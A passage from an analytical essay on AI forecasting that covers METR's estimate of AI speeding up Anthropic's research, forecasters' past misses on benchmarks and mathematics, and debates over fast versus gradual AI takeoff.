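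When METR included AIs from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their AIs more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation would mean that METR's main estimate is too high.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI still couldn't make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

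These conclusions are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details readers would need to judge this are redacted.

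METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself, but readers have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgment for the 80 percent figure.

### What a doubled pace implies

To double the overall pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

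AI capability depends on both better software and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple for overall progress to double (3 × ½ + ½ = 2). If software used to contribute two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the measured speedup and AI's share of it.

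Software progress depends on researchers' labor and experiments. If they matter equally, doubling the pace with the same computing power requires four times the labor, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace from falling. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now lets researchers do about ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. Her figure depends on simple assumptions about how labor and experiments combine, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, so the agreement between the two estimates is only weak support.

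The acceleration doesn't show that r is greater than 1. Better AI could double the pace of research once and then help no further, or it could keep speeding research up until researchers ran short of experiments. Cotra expects more acceleration by default as AI improves, and notes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends, as in the formula, on whether the additional research outpaces the growing difficulty of the problems, and the public part of METR's assessment doesn't measure this.

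### Which shapes fit the data

The time horizon data clearly rule out only one of the five shapes, linear growth. An exponential fits most of the data well. An S-curve is still possible, although the data show no sign of a ceiling yet.

The shorter doubling times since 2023 and the faster progress at Anthropic are both evidence of superexponential growth. But they are also consistent with a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one. In that case the growth rate would not keep rising, and a forecaster who had noticed the change could extend the new line on a logarithmic axis.

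A jump in AI progress is harder to rule out than it first appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public AIs alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, and no other change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased AIs don't fit that pattern. But a forum user, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits the same data quite well. With so few data points, it is hard to distinguish a jump combined with a smaller speedup from a larger speedup without a jump.

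More data should eventually distinguish steady exponential growth from continuing acceleration, but perhaps not soon. Suppose the time horizon behaves like the capability in the formula, the latest doubling took 3.6 months, and r is 1.2. The next four doublings would take just under 11 months. Steady growth would complete only three in that time, so the accelerating time horizon would be about twice as long. One new model wouldn't be enough to tell the two apart, because METR's estimates are too uncertain. Its central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729.

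## What forecasts of AI progress got wrong, and in which direction

Since 2021, researchers have asked professional forecasters, AI researchers and members of the public for predictions about AI with specific dates, many of which have now passed. Most predictions of what AI would be able to do were too low. One would expect this from the experiments on exponential growth, but extrapolating in a straight line is only one way to guess too low. Even a forecaster who understands compounding can extend an exponential with an outdated doubling time, expect fast progress to fall back to an older, slower trend, or overlook a threshold beyond which results improve quickly.

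### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group at Berkeley asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind how well AI would do on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of math competition problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from high school to postgraduate level.

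*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. Forecasters expected the best AI to score 12.7 percent on MATH, but it scored 50.3 percent. On MMLU, they expected 57 percent, and the result was 68 percent. They had thought both results very unlikely. AI also did somewhat better than forecast on a video test, but somewhat worse at recognizing images altered to fool it.

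Part of the error came from Hypermind's website, which limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that AI would score higher in 2026 than it actually did in 2022.

The Hypermind forecasters expected progress on the MATH benchmark to speed up. The best score was 6.9 percent when the contest began, and they predicted 12.7 percent by June 2022, a gain of 5.8 points. The same gain every year would have brought the score to about 30 percent by 2025, but they predicted more than 50 percent. Steinhardt was surprised at the time that they expected so much. Then Google's model Minerva raised the record from 7 to 50 percent in one step, on the day the first forecasts came due. If Google had published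 the result a day later, the record would still have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

Minerva reached its score on MATH three years earlier than the forecasters' curve predicted. Their main mistake was to give too little probability to a sudden large gain. They couldn't have recognized this from the MATH scores alone, but they might have from other benchmarks. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on an earlier language test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year.

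The second round went better for some forecasters. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt scored predictions he had registered in July 2022. AI reached 69.6 percent on MATH, slightly below his median, and did slightly better on MMLU than he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2 percent. One participant suspected that Hypermind's graph of current scores had led less informed forecasters to guess too close to those scores.

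### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and climate or superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

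| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Giving a low probability to something that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. Four such events would be very unlikely if they were independent, but these all depended on the same kind of language model, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

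The same people expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year. Superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

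Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change. A general tendency to expect too little change doesn't easily explain this, because anyone who expected some of the change that occurred should have been more accurate than the no-change rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

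### An outdated doubling time

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, it asked how well AI would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

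The forecast was off by about five years, but the test was small. As a reader of the post noted, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. No earlier AI had solved more than one, though together they had solved three. A forecast could be off by years because an AI solved a few more problems than expected.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, which then stood at 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

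The median expert forecast that the 80 percent time horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months. This matches exponential growth at the old rate METR first published in 2025, a doubling about every seven months. A straight line through the last seven-month doubling would have reached only 2.4 hours. If the 80 percent time horizon instead doubled every 131 days, as the 50 percent time horizon has since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours.

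Over longer periods, the panel expected growth to slow. The median expert thought AI would reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. At a seven-month doubling time, AI would get from 3.4 to 8 hours in about nine months, but in the expert medians this takes at least three years. These forecasts resemble the trend damping in laboratory experiments, though the experts may have had specific reasons to expect a slowdown.

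### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra of METR explained her reasoning in more detail than most forecasters do. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. She was predicting the figure for the end of 2026, about 13 months after that release. The table shows the figures that different assumptions imply.

| Assumption | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
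|---|---|
| Straight line, adding 2.5 hours every seven months | 10 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 18 hours |
| Cotra's median forecast | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 40 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 61 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 109 hours |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She couldn't tell whether growth had recently sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, which corresponds to doubling every 5.7 months. Her forecast is more than twice what a straight line gives, so she wasn't thinking linearly. The straight line adds 2.5 hours every seven months, the same amount gained in the last doubling, from 2.5 to 5 hours.

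Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, so she gave only about a one in five chance that the time horizon would grow faster than METR later estimated it had grown since 2023. METR published that estimate, and the 89-day figure for growth since 2024, about two weeks after her forecast.

In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra wrote in March that her January forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Press reports in November said GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about 40 hours, a working week. If the reports are right, her January median was too low, but her revised guess may prove too high.

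### Halfway between two trends

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored his own and other people's predictions in October 2026. His largest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of them at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and 94 percent by September 2026.

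Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had improved faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, with steady exponential growth, a score that rises from 2 to 4 percent will later rise from 10 to 20 percent in the same amount of time, not from 10 to 12.

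The second reason is that a person who studies AI trends professionally showed exponential growth bias. But multiplying scores is only a guide when they are low, because no score can exceed 100 percent.

The first reason is different because choosing the halfway point may have been sensible. A short burst of fast progress can be luck, and a forecaster who always expects it to continue will often be wrong. Todd and Cotra both hedged between the two trends, and this time the faster one continued. Repeated misses in the same direction are a reason to hedge less, though this result doesn't show that hedging is a bad rule. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterward.

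Forecasters also underestimated AI revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year may be too high.

### The threshold in mathematics

The largest forecasting errors were about unsolved mathematical problems. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the group's December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. AI did so less than two years after the survey.

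On September 5, 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that a smoothly driven fluid can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI had begun training that AI eight days earlier. About 10,000 copies of it found the answer some 88 hours after the first ones started work, according to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, then 167 years old, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

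The researchers in the survey couldn't have made this error by extrapolating a trend, because there was none. A famous problem is either solved or unsolved, so AI's record on the Millennium problems stayed at zero until AI solved one. To predict the date, the researchers would have needed to know how capable an AI had to be and when AI would reach that level. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. He thought having new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving problems whose answers are already known, as in FrontierMath.

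The survey answers were also rough guesses. Katja Grace, who organized the survey, warns in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that answers change with the wording of a question and that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Most researchers had noticed that AI was speeding up. In the first survey of the series, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 65 percent said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 11 percent said it had been faster in the first.

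People may also move a threshold once AI has passed it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago, even skeptical computer scientists would have agreed that it would be time to panic about AI when it solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now call each such achievement unsurprising and name a new one that would change their minds.

### Forecasts that were too early

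Forecasters have also often overestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for one to beat the champion. Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do".

Self-driving cars have a similar history. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none by the end of 2020. Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened a driverless service to the public that October, but only in part of the Phoenix area. A car that makes one serious mistake every thousand miles can give an impressive demonstration, yet it is far too dangerous to work without a driver. Forecasters who saw the demonstrations thought the cars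 were closer to the necessary reliability than they were, the opposite of the mistake that the mathematics forecasters later made about how close AI was to a threshold.

AI company leaders have made many predictions that did not come true by the date they gave. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. The wrong forecasts included Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by then. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

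These verdicts don't distinguish a forecast that was six months early from one that was 30 years early. Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. The website also features the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament are better evidence about forecasters in general because the organizers chose the questions beforehand and recorded every participant's answer.

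Systematic records haven't always shown forecasts to be too low. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, cited by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

The choice of question probably matters too. Benchmark designers look for problems that current AIs fail at, and companies then work on those problems, so scores start low and can rise quickly. The wider economy changes more slowly. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says there hasn't been one. A forecast based on benchmark scores alone would probably have overestimated the economic effect.

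### How forecasters revised their dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. For most of 2025 and 2026, actual progress was slower than in the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the actual pace at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's in April 2026. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

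The group regularly publishes its median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

One reason for the change in April was that both men now thought METR's time horizon was doubling faster. Both had estimated a doubling time of five and a half months, which Kokotajlo cut to four months and Lifland to four and a half.

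In November, the group made a larger change after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AIs about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast, so the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *"I was seriously wrong"* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

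The group's surprise can't come from linear thinking, because its model includes AI speeding up AI research. Even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4 percent. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall speedup were only 1.3. In that case, the model's forecast might not have been far off, and the new dates could be an overreaction to one uncertain measurement.

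Other forecasters have moved much less. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a similar date from a much older poll, whose respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The comparison is loose because the definitions differ.

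LEAP also asked its panel twice how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means comparable to electricity and 9 comparable to agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Many of these people had seen AI exceed their benchmark forecasts, but they may reasonably doubt that benchmark scores are good evidence of AI's effect on society.

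### Solar power

Official projections of solar power are the best-known example of experts underestimating another technology. The International Energy Agency's 2010 *World Energy Outlook* projected about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2024. Actual capacity passed that level in early 2015.

The world had about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010, so reaching 180 by the agency's projected date would have taken only about ten more a year. Installers had added about 17 in 2010 alone. Even if yearly additions had stayed at that level, capacity would have reached 180 gigawatts in early 2019, five years before the agency's date. The agency finished its report before the 2010 total was available, but its later reports also often projected roughly constant yearly additions, and therefore linear growth in total capacity, while actual additions kept growing.

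This looks more like linear thinking than most of the AI forecasts do, but the agency used a detailed computer model rather than intuition. It also says its scenarios show what would happen under particular government policies and aren't predictions. The low numbers could come from assumptions about subsidies and costs rather than from a poor intuition for compound growth. Solar power is also an example people remember because its growth lasted, whereas the 2022 tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture overestimated progress.

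### What exponential growth bias explains

Errors from exponential growth bias start small and grow with time, but many of the errors about AI were large almost immediately. The MATH forecast was wrong by a factor of four within a year, and the mathematics survey's 30-year forecast was overtaken within two years. Exponential growth bias could produce such large errors so soon only if the underlying growth were extremely fast. A single jump or a misjudged threshold explains them more easily.

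Forecasters such as Steinhardt and Todd also improved after seeing their mistakes, whereas instruction and experience didn't help the participants in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment. This suggests that some of the professional forecasters' errors came from outdated information, which is easier to correct than intuition.

Todd describes the bias in his own reasoning, and it may explain some of the lowest forecasts by superforecasters and the public, though most of them didn't explain their numbers in enough detail to tell. If people compound at too low a rate, as Wagenaar theorized, their forecasts could also look as if they were based on an outdated doubling time. But actual use of an outdated doubling time is a simpler explanation in the clearest cases, since LEAP's median expert matched the rate METR had published and Cotra explained how she had adjusted the older trend.

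Exponential growth bias therefore probably accounts for a minority of the error among professional forecasters, though there is too little evidence to estimate a percentage. It can't explain the forecasts that were too high. Most of the low forecasts whose reasoning is known came from choosing too slow a trend or misjudging how close AI was to a new ability. Better intuition for exponential growth would not have corrected either mistake.

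## Is expecting gradual change a bias or a reasoned default?

Most low AI forecasts whose reasoning we know came from choosing too slow a trend or misjudging how close AI was to a new ability. Writers who blame intuition make a broader claim about everyone who expects AI to change things gradually. Their argument works only if this expectation rests on a cognitive error, and if takeoff has a shape that people making this error would fail to foresee.

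### The case for a bias

Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser argued for the claim in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He compared talk of an AI bubble to reactions in the first weeks of COVID-19. PPC Land quotes him as saying that most commentators failed to take the pandemic seriously "long after" the exponential trend had made its timing and scale obvious.

He saw the same failure in how people talk about AI. Some see AI make errors in work it couldn't attempt a few years ago and conclude that it will never do the work well. Others chat with two successive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has stopped.

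Schrittwieser then extended METR's trend and predicted that AI would complete eight-hour tasks by mid-2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. From there, one doubling every seven months would have brought AI to eight hours around the end of August 2026. But according to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026. So Schrittwieser's prediction was too cautious, at least for a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent, the best AI that METR had measured by May reached only about three hours.

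But the people he describes were not extending a straight line. Someone who judges AI by its current mistakes assumes it will hardly change, which looks more like anchoring on the present level. Someone who notices no difference between two models may be right about their own conversations, because the older model could already handle them.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that when people put human-level AI decades away, they are often just reporting how hard it seems with the tools they know. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can make this mistake. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he started up the first reactor.

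Yudkowsky picked these cases knowing how they ended. A fair sample would also include people who wrongly thought success was close, such as Herbert Simon, who expected that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. Still, the cases show that a task can seem far off to an expert shortly before someone does it, so the sense that a task is hard is weak evidence for a slow takeoff. Many people who expect gradual change give reasons other than this sense of difficulty.

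### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about takeoff in 2008 and has defended much the same position since. He argues that most technological progress consists of many small improvements by many teams who learn from one another. If a hundred independent improvements each make AI 5 percent better, together they make it 131 times better without a sudden jump. A team that finds one improvement first gets only slightly ahead, and would have to find a great many alone to leave everyone else behind.

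AI would be an exception if a few ideas mattered far more in it than in other fields. Citations offer a rough check. Filippo Radicchi and colleagues found in *Universality of citation distributions* (2008) that a few papers get most of the citations in every field they studied, including a branch of computer science. The degree of concentration was about the same across fields after adjusting for how much each field cites.

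The history of AI training is less favorable to Hanson. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why training an equally good AI took so much less computing power in 2023 than in 2012. They could account for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency. Most of it came from one change, the switch from an older design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Yet even this switch didn't cause a jump of that size, because the transformer's advantage was small at first and became enormous only as developers spent more on larger training runs.

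So a single idea can matter as much as Yudkowsky expected and still take years to show its full effect. Hanson's argument is also about how large each improvement is, not how fast improvements arrive. A hundred small ones could arrive in one month if AI were finding them.

### A slightly worse version first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something valuable, someone will usually have built one that is slightly worse. An AI that made researchers 50 percent more productive would already be worth a fortune, so developers wouldn't wait for one that made researchers a hundred times more productive. The world would therefore change a lot before the most powerful systems arrived.

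He answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build rockets, so an easy improvement went unused until humans happened to get it. AI developers are always looking for such improvements, he argued, and would find an easy one early.

Yudkowsky replies that some things have no useful worse version. For example, a lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction won't produce a nuclear explosion. Christiano's argument also assumes that many developers are working on the problem and that others can see their results. Many developers are clearly working on AI, but the assumption about visible results is weaker. When a company keeps its intermediate models to itself, outsiders see a sudden jump where its own staff saw gradual progress.

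In 2025, developers greatly expanded a kind of training that rewards successful answers, which provided one test of the argument. That August, ryan_greenblatt wrote that this expansion had given rise to fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. If they had been right, AI might have reached an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, which is about what Christiano would have predicted.

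The outcome of a public bet, by contrast, favored Yudkowsky. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. They agreed that gold would count as one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, doubling the odds in his favor. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025.

But in 2024 Google DeepMind's system had scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold, and its successor scored 35 in 2025. A slightly worse version did come first, and Christiano was wrong mainly about the pace. Speed improved much more than the score. The 2024 system had needed up to three days for some problems, while its successor finished within the contest's four and a half hours.

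### How often technologies have jumped

To test the expectation of gradual change, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the size of ships, the span of bridges and the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic. Ten events clearly produced a jump equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 others produced smaller or less certain jumps.

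Some of the ten brought in a new kind of technology. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, cut the time to send a short message from more than a week to hours. Nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per kilogram by the equivalent of thousands of years of earlier progress. In 1987, physicists discovered a ceramic that superconducts at 93 kelvin, while the record until 1986 had been 23. Others were familiar things that someone decided to build very large, such as the *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge.

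About a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump. That figure is an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to have jumps. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years. At that rate, AI would have about a 1 percent chance of such a jump in the next decade.

Counting records instead of years changes the result a lot. About 1.4 percent of new records were large jumps. At that rate, if AI sets ten new records a year on some measure, the chance of a large jump is 13 percent each year. Neither estimate is very reliable, because many of the historical trends moved slowly for centuries, while AI sets records constantly, mostly by small margins.

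Measuring jumps in years of progress also sets a very high standard for anything that grows fast. For a time horizon that doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold increase. An overnight jump from two hours to 40 would equal only two and a half years of progress, well short of the ten that AI Impacts requires to call a jump moderate. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current wave of AI in 2012, also fell short of ten years. So AI could follow the historical pattern and still change faster than anyone could prepare for.

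### Bottlenecks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. After the first power stations opened in the 1880s, factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because they had to be redesigned around many small motors instead of one big steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

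Economists make a related argument about "weak links", or production bottlenecks. Suppose a project has ten steps that take a week each. If AI makes nine of them a hundred times faster, the project takes about 1.1 weeks instead of ten, so it is only about nine times faster. As long as a person still takes a week to do the last step, the project can't get more than ten times faster, however good AI becomes at the others. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites work on weak links by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion may become detectable only after 2100.

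The same example can support a sudden change. If AI then learns the tenth step too, the project goes from nine times faster to a hundred times faster at once. Weak links limit AI's effects only until AI can do every step. Jones and Tonetti's conclusion also depends on their assumptions. Their model gives ordinary growth under some assumptions and growth above 20 percent a year under others, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026).

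Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that someone can recognize exponential progress in AI and still expect its effects to be gradual. They think the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they expect economic growth of perhaps 4 to 5 percent a year over the next 10 to 15 years, which would double output in about 16 years, and consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely.

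People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI research doesn't have to wait for factories, hospitals or regulators. A laboratory can use its own AI the day training finishes, and METR found signs that this is already speeding up work at Anthropic. The remaining bottleneck would be judgment, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see AI fall short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports. If this weakness lasts, it would limit how much AI can speed up the laboratories' research.

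### Benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that the benchmark curves themselves are misleading. Besides the 33-fold gap at OpenAI, he found a 41-fold gap at Google between benchmark estimates and the company's internal figure for real work, both at an 80 percent success rate. For the best AI available on September 1, 2026, the benchmarks implied 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes.

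A gap of this size would delay an exponential without stopping it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take three years if the time horizon doubles every seven months and a year and a half if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, starting from different levels. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, performance on real work is improving more slowly than performance on the benchmark, and each new benchmark record will indicate less about real work than the last, but five months of data from one company can't show whether it will continue.

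Naam also answers critics who say that staff sometimes ask for the impossible. The objection matters because impossible requests make an 80 percent success rate harder to reach. If no one can do 15 percent of the requests, AI has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and if 20 percent are impossible, it has to succeed on all the others. Staff may also give harder work to better AI, which would hide some of the improvement. However, METR itself found that AI does worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

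Errors in estimating how long people take on tasks don't seem to explain the benchmark trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in these estimates. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. The paper did not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also distort the trend.

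### The S-curve that didn't bend

Ge and colleagues gave a different reason to expect less, since their S-curve had its inflection point in June 2025. This forecast can now be checked against later data. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the curve ran close to the data, so its midpoint can't have been much higher. The ceiling would then be about four and a half hours, or about seven hours on METR's newer set of tasks, where GPT-5 had a longer time horizon.

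Claude Opus 4.6 was above both in February 2026, with an estimate of 12 hours, although the low end of its range was just over five hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly do tasks of about 40 hours, which is far too high to fit the curve, even with a generous allowance for error.

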